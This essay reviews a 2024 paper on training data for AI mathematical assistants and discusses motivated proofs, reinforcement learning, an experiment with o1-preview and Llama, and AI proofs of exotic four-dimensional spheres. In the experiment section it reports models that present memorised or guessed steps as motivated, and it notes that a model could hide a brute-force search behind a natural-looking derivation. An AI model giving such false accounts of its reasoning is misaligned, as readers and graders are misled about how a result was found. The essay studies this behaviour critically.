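The second result allows a closer comparison, because the authors had written out a workflow for it. Two manifolds are homeomorphic if one can match their points continuously in both directions, and diffeomorphic if one can do so smoothly in both directions. Homeomorphic manifolds that are not diffeomorphic form an exotic pair. The workflow for finding one in four dimensions starts with constructing two manifolds, drawing diagrams of them, and showing that every loop in them shrinks to a point. One then shows that they have the same intersection form, an algebraic record of how surfaces inside them cross. A 1982 theorem of Michael Freedman then implies that they are homeomorphic. One next tries to prove them diffeomorphic with standard moves. If that fails, one computes their Seiberg–Witten invariants, which count solutions of equations from physics, to show that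 they are not diffeomorphic.

In six papers dated 4 December 2026, OpenAI's internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing exotic spheres, which are homeomorphic but not diffeomorphic to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere. The broad plan matches the workflow in "Data for Mathematical Copilots", since one needs a space with the topology of the sphere and a way to tell it apart from the ordinary sphere. But the workflow's last step fails here because the standard Seiberg–Witten count depends on arbitrary choices unless the manifold has enough independent two-dimensional surfaces of a certain kind. A sphere has none, which is also why its intersection form is empty.

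The model distinguished the spheres in two other ways. The lead paper uses skein lasagna modules, which Kim Morrison, Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich defined. *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (Morrison, 2026) describes the idea. One cuts some small balls out of the manifold, draws a surface in what remains so that it meets the edge of each ball in knotted loops, and labels each ball using Khovanov homology, an invariant of such loops. The module records which labelled surfaces count as equivalent. According to *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (Yang, 2026), the model built surfaces from pairs of parallel, oppositely oriented tori and proved that their classes in the module are linearly independent, which distinguishes the new spaces from the ordinary sphere.

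The proof in Lean took the other route. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), it uses a count of nonabelian monopoles to rule out a smooth match for one construction. Nonabelian monopoles are solutions of equations related to the Seiberg–Witten equations, but with symmetries whose order matters. The Lean proof establishes that an exotic sphere exists, but does not cover the other papers' further results, such as the existence of infinitely many. On 5 December, Morrison began a public project to formalise the Khovanov route as well.

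So a system that followed this workflow exactly would have stopped at its last step. Frieder and his co-authors also give a more general workflow: choose a suitable invariant, compute it for both objects and compare the results. That one fits, but it doesn't specify which invariant to choose. Some of the necessary knowledge was in ordinary research papers. Morrison writes that the Khovanov proof follows a programme Morrison had helped develop, and mathematicians had already used lasagna modules to detect other exotic manifolds. This is some evidence against the idea that papers omit too much for a model to learn research from them.

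A benchmark can also be too specific about the method. Epoch AI, a research group, set the conjecture as a challenge for AI in *The Smooth Four-Dimensional Poincaré Conjecture*. It asked for an explicit knot that would yield a counterexample, together with a certificate, and warned that this method might fail even if the conjecture was false. OpenAI's model later disproved the conjecture by a different method.

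Gowers has since made a much stronger judgement about AI than the one in the 2024 text. *As mathematicians grapple with AI, divisions are multiplying* (Allison, 2026) quotes him as writing that even if models stop improving, humans will probably find it very difficult to compete with them at solving mathematical problems. Gowers had helped to verify one of OpenAI's earlier proofs.

### Learning from checkable answers

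Models could instead learn research skills through reinforcement learning. A program checks each attempt at a problem, either by comparing the final answer with a stored one or by running a proof through Lean, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. These attempts may contain false starts and corrections that textbooks leave out, so the model generates its own process data.

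In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained mainly in this way, without human-written solutions to imitate at that stage. Its accuracy on problems from an American school competition rose from about 16% to over 70%, and nobody had to write out a workflow for each type of problem. But the model had first read an enormous amount of human text, so the result doesn't show that human accounts of reasoning are useless.

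Frieder and colleagues recommended reinforcement learning for some tasks, such as searching for counterexamples. One can treat such a search as a game in which the model builds an object step by step and wins if the object violates the conjecture, which proves the conjecture false. But they presented reinforcement learning as a tool for particular workflows, not as a general way to learn how to reason.

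The method depends on the checker, and a model that never solves a problem gets no reward to learn from. Developers need a model to grade proofs written in prose, and the grader's errors would become part of the training. The explanation is weakest for work that no program can reliably check, such as finding the right definitions or deciding whether a new theory is worth developing.

A May 2026 experiment with *ResearchMath-14K*, a large set of research-level training problems, supports one part of it. When two models graded a sample of the solution attempts used in training, they rated only about 4% as correct. Even so, training on the dataset raised the scores of models from three families by 2.1 points on graduate- and research-level benchmarks, while two existing datasets changed them by 0.0 and −0.5 points. So models can learn something from attempts that mostly fail, perhaps because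 these contain more varied reasoning. However, the models were trained to imitate recorded attempts, not through reinforcement learning, and the gain was small. The comparison also partly supports Frieder and his co-authors, since research-level material helped where the existing datasets did not.

### Private training data

OpenAI's 2026 results refute the judgement that autonomous systems were out of reach, but not the claim that such systems need process data, because outsiders don't know what OpenAI trained its model on. The company could have paid mathematicians to write out their reasoning, relied on reinforcement learning, or combined the two.

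Public datasets, at least, probably don't explain the marked improvement in models' ability to settle conjectures. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (Boldt, 2026) dates that improvement to late 2025, and CrowdMath, with its 164 chains, appeared in June 2026.

OpenAI does have a great deal of process data of another kind. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the company gave its model about 4,000 open problems to obtain the 372 results of 6 October, so it must have had unsuccessful attempts at some 3,600 problems, the kind of dead ends that CrowdMath omits. It published the prompts for only ten results, with a compressed summary of the model's attempts at each. OpenAI calls the manuscripts of its later October release "a form of raw research data", but a manuscript presents a finished proof without the search that led to it.

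Secrecy makes it hard to establish even where a proof came from. When OpenAI announced a major result in September 2026, mathematicians were already exchanging rumours about the proof's origins, Howlett reported in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. OpenAI denied all the allegations, and outsiders could not check the denial against its training data.

Researchers without access to such a company can still make the comparison missing from the 2024 paper. They could train one copy of an open model on finished proofs and another on the same proofs with a record of how people found them, then give both the same reinforcement learning. If the second copy did no better on new research problems, process data would look unnecessary for proving theorems, at least at that scale.

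## Motivated proofs and the test of two language models

Most existing proofs come with no record of how anyone found them, and it is usually too late to make one. But a mathematician can still write a motivated proof, one that makes clear where each step comes from, for an old theorem. In the examples Frieder and colleagues give, the proof needs an object with certain properties, such as a number or a set. An unmotivated proof presents the object and verifies that it works, while a motivated proof shows how to arrive at it.

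### An inverse and a missing set

The authors' example from algebra is a theorem about commutative rings, which are systems where one can add, subtract and multiply much as with whole numbers. An element x of a ring is nilpotent if some power of it is zero. The theorem is that if x is nilpotent, 1 + x has an inverse, meaning an element y with (1 + x)y = 1.

The usual proof takes a number r with xʳ = 0 and writes down

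y = 1 − x + x² − x³ + … ± xʳ⁻¹.

Multiplying by 1 + x cancels everything except 1 and a term in xʳ, which is zero. The proof is complete, but a student who could not have guessed the formula learns nothing about how to find it.

The motivated version treats y as an unknown. The only elements one knows about are 1 and x, so the most general candidate is a polynomial a₀ + a₁x + … + aₘxᵐ with whole-number coefficients. Multiplying it by 1 + x gives

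a₀ + (a₁ + a₀)x + (a₂ + a₁)x² + … + (aₘ + aₘ₋₁)xᵐ + aₘxᵐ⁺¹.

For this to equal 1, it is enough if a₀ = 1, aₖ = −aₖ₋₁ for each later coefficient, and aₘ = 0. (The paper has aₖ = aₖ₋₁ for the middle condition, a misprint that would make every coefficient 1.) But the first two conditions make the coefficients alternate between 1 and −1, so the last condition fails. We have not yet used the hypothesis that xʳ = 0. If we choose m = r − 1, the last term is zero whatever aₘ is, and we get the formula above.

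One can check this in arithmetic modulo 8, which keeps only the remainder after division by 8. Here x = 2 is nilpotent because 2³ = 8 = 0. The formula gives y = 1 − 2 + 4 = 3, and 1 + x is also 3, so their product is 9 = 1. With x = 1, which is not nilpotent, 1 + x = 2 has no inverse. The motivated proof shows where the hypothesis is needed, because the search for y cannot continue without it.

The proof of Cantor's theorem can be motivated similarly. Suppose a function f assigns to each element of a set X some subset of X. The theorem states that f always misses at least one subset. The usual proof defines the set of all x that do not belong to f(x) and shows that f misses it. To find this set, one looks for a subset S of elements with some property P, leaving P undecided. S must differ from f(y) for every y, and two sets differ if some element belongs to only one of them. The only element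 available is y itself, so one tries to put y in S exactly when y is not in f(y). P is therefore the property that an element x does not belong to f(x). If X = {1, 2} and f sends both elements to {1}, for example, then S = {2}.

### From Pólya to standard moves

The idea of a motivated proof goes back to George Pólya, a mathematician best known for writing about how people solve problems. In a 1949 article in the American Mathematical Monthly, Pólya proved an inequality about infinite sums by introducing, at the start, a sequence whose first n numbers multiply to (n + 1)ⁿ. The sequence makes the proof work, but a reader can't tell why anyone would choose it. Pólya then explained how someone might come to look for such a sequence. The philosopher Rebecca Morris made the idea more precise in 2019. On Morris's account, a proof is motivated if mathematicians can identify what each step is for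 and where it could reasonably have come from.

Gowers has tried to build something like this into software. Ganesalingam and Gowers (2013) wrote a program that produced proofs in human-style prose, which they said was possible only because it closely mirrored how mathematicians think. *Reflections on Timothy Gowers' Manifesto* (2022) reports that on 28 April 2022 Gowers announced a new team for automated theorem proving and released a 54-page manifesto. The team wanted a finite set of "move types" that could generate every proof a human would judge to be motivated. The opposite of a motivated proof is one that pulls a rabbit out of a hat. Gowers (2022) gave a clear example in *What library reasoning is acceptable in a motivated proof?*, which is choosing an object that is not in any sense "present" in the problem so far. By this test, the formula for y is a rabbit if it comes first, but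 the polynomial with unknown coefficients is not, since it is built from 1 and x.

### Why score a proof for motivation?

Frieder and colleagues want AI proofs to be motivated as well as correct. Their simplest reason is that readers of a motivated proof learn how they might discover similar results. They also conjecture that a model able to write such proofs will generalise better to new problems. Most published proofs are not fully motivated, so a model that recites one from its training data should score badly. Requiring motivation should also limit brute-force search, so that scores depend more on reasoning and less on computing power.

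The argument about readers holds no matter how the model found its proof, but the argument about brute force has a gap, because a grader normally sees only the finished text. A model could try a thousand candidates, keep the one that works and write a natural-looking derivation of it. o1-preview, one of the two models in the paper's experiment, reasoned at length out of the user's sight before it answered.

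### Writing motivated proofs

For the experiment, the authors chose five elementary results that each require a small construction. Two were Cantor's theorem and the theorem on nilpotent elements. The others were to find:

- a set of n whole numbers whose pairwise sums take only 2n − 1 different values ("small doubling");
- a polynomial that gives the sum 0 + 1 + … + n;
- numbers n for which φ(n)/n is as close to 1 as one likes, where φ(n) counts the numbers up to n that share no factor with n ("large totients").

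For each of five results, Frieder and co-authors gave o1-preview and Llama 3.2-90B a definition of motivated proof and a motivated proof of each of the other four, then asked for a motivated proof of the remaining one. They tested the models on every problem twice, adding unmotivated proofs for contrast the second time. If a model failed, they pointed out the unmotivated step and let it try once more.

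Both models usually tried to motivate the object rather than simply announce it, but the motivation was often false. On Cantor's theorem, o1-preview wrote that "an important question arises", namely whether x belongs to f(x). That question is the whole idea of the proof, and the model gave no reason for asking it. On the same problem, Llama claimed both that x belongs to f(x) and that it does not, then wrote down the correct set anyway. Frieder and co-authors think Llama had seen the result in training and was rationalising it afterwards. Adding unmotivated examples helped slightly, but also made the models more likely to present an unmotivated step as motivated.

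The models did best on large totients, where o1-preview succeeded both times and Llama once. This may be because the calculation leads almost directly to the answer. The ratio φ(n)/n is the product of 1 − 1/p over the primes p that divide n, so it is close to 1 when n has few prime factors and they are all large. A single large prime is enough. For Cantor's theorem and small doubling, the authors judged none of the responses sufficiently motivated.

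### Recognising motivated proofs

The authors then tested whether the models could judge motivation, since a reliable judge would make larger experiments possible. They used 18 proofs: a motivated and an unmotivated human proof of each result, an unmotivated machine proof of each, and the three best machine proofs from the writing test. Each model judged every proof three times.

| Proofs | o1-preview correct | Llama correct |
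|---|---|---|
| Human, motivated | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Machine, motivated | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Human, unmotivated | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Machine, unmotivated | 13 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Total | 52 of 54 | 33 of 54 |

Llama's score of 33 out of 54 is poor, since always answering "unmotivated" would score 30 and always answering "motivated" would score 24. Llama correctly classified 22 of the 24 motivated cases but only 11 of the 30 unmotivated ones.

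The authors suggest that surface features misled Llama. The unmotivated machine proofs were its own failed attempts at motivated ones, so they were long and chatty. This can't be the full explanation, because Llama also accepted the short human-written unmotivated proofs of Cantor's theorem and the nilpotent result every time. (The detailed results credit it with three correct answers on the nilpotent proof, but the row, column and grand totals all require zero.)

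When the authors showed the models a motivated and an unmotivated proof together and asked which was which, o1-preview was right 43 times out of 48 and Llama 37 times. Guessing would give 24 correct answers on average. Llama's errors came almost entirely from the problem about nilpotent elements, where it was right 2 times out of 12, compared with 35 out of 36 on the other problems. With only five problems, one unusual problem can change the overall impression of a model, and repeating each question three times does little to help.

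The labels are a bigger weakness, because the authors decided themselves which proofs were motivated and did not measure whether other mathematicians would agree. For small doubling, their unmotivated proof takes the set {1, 2, …, n}, whose sums run from 2 to 2n. Many people would try that set first, and Gowers's later rules explicitly allow trying the simplest available object. Someone who knows the geometric series might also find nothing mysterious in the formula for y. A model that classified such a proof differently from the authors would not necessarily be misapplying the concept.

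The test materials also had flaws. The authors corrected minor errors in some machine-written proofs and removed opening and closing sentences that contained the phrase "motivated proof". If the appendix reproduces their own nilpotent proof exactly, the models received it with the misprinted condition. The authors drew no strong conclusions from the experiment. Both models are now two years old, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest as evidence about AI. Its most useful finding for anyone designing a new test is that models can produce the style of a motivated proof without the substance. A new test therefore needs unmotivated proofs written in the same style.

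Later researchers have looked for qualities that are easier to score. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) introduces ProofRank, a benchmark that scores AI-written proofs on more than correctness. The paper notes that mathematicians may disagree about which proof is more elegant and that the right amount of detail depends on the reader, so it uses measurable proxies for quality. Most of these proxies correlate only weakly with a model's accuracy, so a developer could not infer them from an accuracy score. This supports scoring proofs for more than correctness, although Goodhart's law applies to these proxies too.

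### A story told afterwards

A sceptic might object that a motivated proof is just a plausible story someone makes up once they know the answer. The account of Cantor's theorem above is tidy, but there is no reason to think Cantor found the proof that way. Training a model on such stories might teach it to make them up, which is roughly what o1-preview and Llama did.

The best reply is that a motivated proof has to show how someone who did not know the answer could have reached it by natural steps, not how it was actually found. A reconstruction can meet that test, and other people can check it. In *Creating a database of motivated proofs* (September 2025), Gowers rejected the idea of simply collecting people's accounts of how they found things. He wrote that an idea's origin can be hard to remember even seconds later, and that such an account may be too much about the person and too little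 about why the proof was feasible to discover.

Gowers's group plans to enforce the test with a web platform on which users cannot type in mathematics. They can only select expressions already on the screen, click buttons and accept or reject "obvious" suggestions. Users who need an object x with a certain property can let the system create a placeholder, continue the proof and note which properties x turns out to need, much as the nilpotent proof does with its unknown coefficients. They can also ask about a special case or drop a hypothesis. The initial target was about 1,000 proofs within two years. In March 2026, Gowers (2026) described a working prototype as very preliminary and lacking many necessary features.

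This answers much of the objection, but it makes the proposal less like the 2024 one, in which Frieder and colleagues asked for data that "faithfully represents the process of proof discovery". A structured motivated proof represents a process that could have happened, and it may contain none of the failed attempts of a real search. Natural steps also don't guarantee that the proof can be found. If there are ten obvious moves at every point and the proof takes 20 moves, somebody still has to choose well among 10²⁰ possible sequences.

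The meaning of "obvious" is also unstable. Gowers proposed a rule of thumb that using a known theorem is obvious if ChatGPT suggests it early when given a fair prompt. For example, when he asked for a point where a function on the real numbers equals 1, its second suggestion was the intermediate value theorem. As models get stronger, more will count as obvious by this rule, including ideas that would astonish a human reader. Gowers foresaw that the rule might let in a "rabbit", an idea that seems to come from nowhere, and planned to have moderators check the entries. Tying the rule to an older model would probably be safer.

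Gowers also wanted the database because he thought that models trained on ordinary papers learn to "guess and check", proposing an object and seeing whether it works, and would plateau below research level. His prediction of a plateau failed within a year. In August 2026, after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, Gowers wrote in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that he had not necessarily expected to see one of them solved in his lifetime. That problem concerns how large a network can be before colouring its links with k colours forces a triangle of a single colour.

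The same post lists eight ways to find an example, including picking one at random, building it step by step, and leaving parts undefined until the proof requires them. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* counts four of the eight as well suited to machines because they benefit from broad knowledge or many attempts. Leaving parts undefined, the method behind both of the 2024 examples, is not one of the four. If that is right, models can find remarkable objects without following the kind of route a motivated proof describes, and someone would have to supply the motivation later.

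### AI proofs as explanations

Several mathematicians have described that later work as the new bottleneck. At a Stanford symposium in May 2026, Terence Tao divided proof-writing into generation, verification and "digestion", in which people turn a proof into something they understand and can teach. According to *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, a student's account of the event, Tao observed that language models largely treat the interesting and routine parts of a proof alike, so a deep inequality may get no more space than an obvious simplification. He also imagined a problem whose solution was fully verified but that no human expert could give a talk on.

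*Mathematics in the age of AI* (August 2026) similarly complains that AI tools have a "decidedly mixed record with proof exposition". AI-written texts often fail to relate a result to earlier work, or to give the overview a reader needs to decide whether the argument is worth their time. A motivated proof would not necessarily fix this, because it can explain where every step comes from without explaining why the theorem matters.

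Some models also succeed by methods that people avoid. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford told Scientific American that, in the second round of First Proof, an AI solved one problem with a strategy that the problem's authors had considered and found too tedious. Such a proof may be well motivated, since experts had thought of the approach themselves, but a long calculation can still give little insight into why the result is true.

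People have digested other AI proofs quite quickly. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. The disproof used deep tools from algebraic number theory, and the mathematician Will Sawin soon published a refinement with an explicit bound. Kim Morrison could also explain the idea behind one of OpenAI's proofs about exotic spheres. These famous results attracted leading experts, but most of the hundreds of manuscripts that OpenAI released in October are unlikely to get as much attention.

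Mathematicians whose fields AI has entered have often discussed matters other than how well it explains its proofs. OpenAI's August results included the first non-sofic group, roughly a group that shuffles of finite sets cannot approximate. *Henry Bradford*, a Plus Maths interview with a Cambridge mathematician in that field, covered how much credit belongs to human work and how much of the excitement is hype. In Vienna, Nathanaël Berestycki called the moment a tipping point and found it "a bit gut wrenching" to see beloved problems solved in batches, as Schmitt (2026) reported in *Can AI do maths without mathematicians?* Vera Fischer objected to the idea that mathematics is only about solving problems. Her objection is a reason to ask whether AI proofs explain well, though neither remark answers that question.

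Writers on AI and mathematics agree more about the value of understanding than about who should produce it. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, expect mathematicians to spend more of their time interpreting AI results and developing new forms of exposition. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, thinks human understanding could stall if academic institutions do not adapt, but that people can deepen it even as new mathematics depends on it less. András Juhász, who co-wrote the 2024 text, wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the goal should be to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whether humans or AI make the discoveries. On that view, a motivated proof is valuable even if no model needs it for training.

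Competition with AI may make such proofs harder to write. Fischer told Schmitt that people now worry about discussing partial results in public, because anyone in the audience could give them to an AI and finish the work first. Frieder and his co-authors had hoped to collect accounts of discovery at seminars and conferences, among other places.
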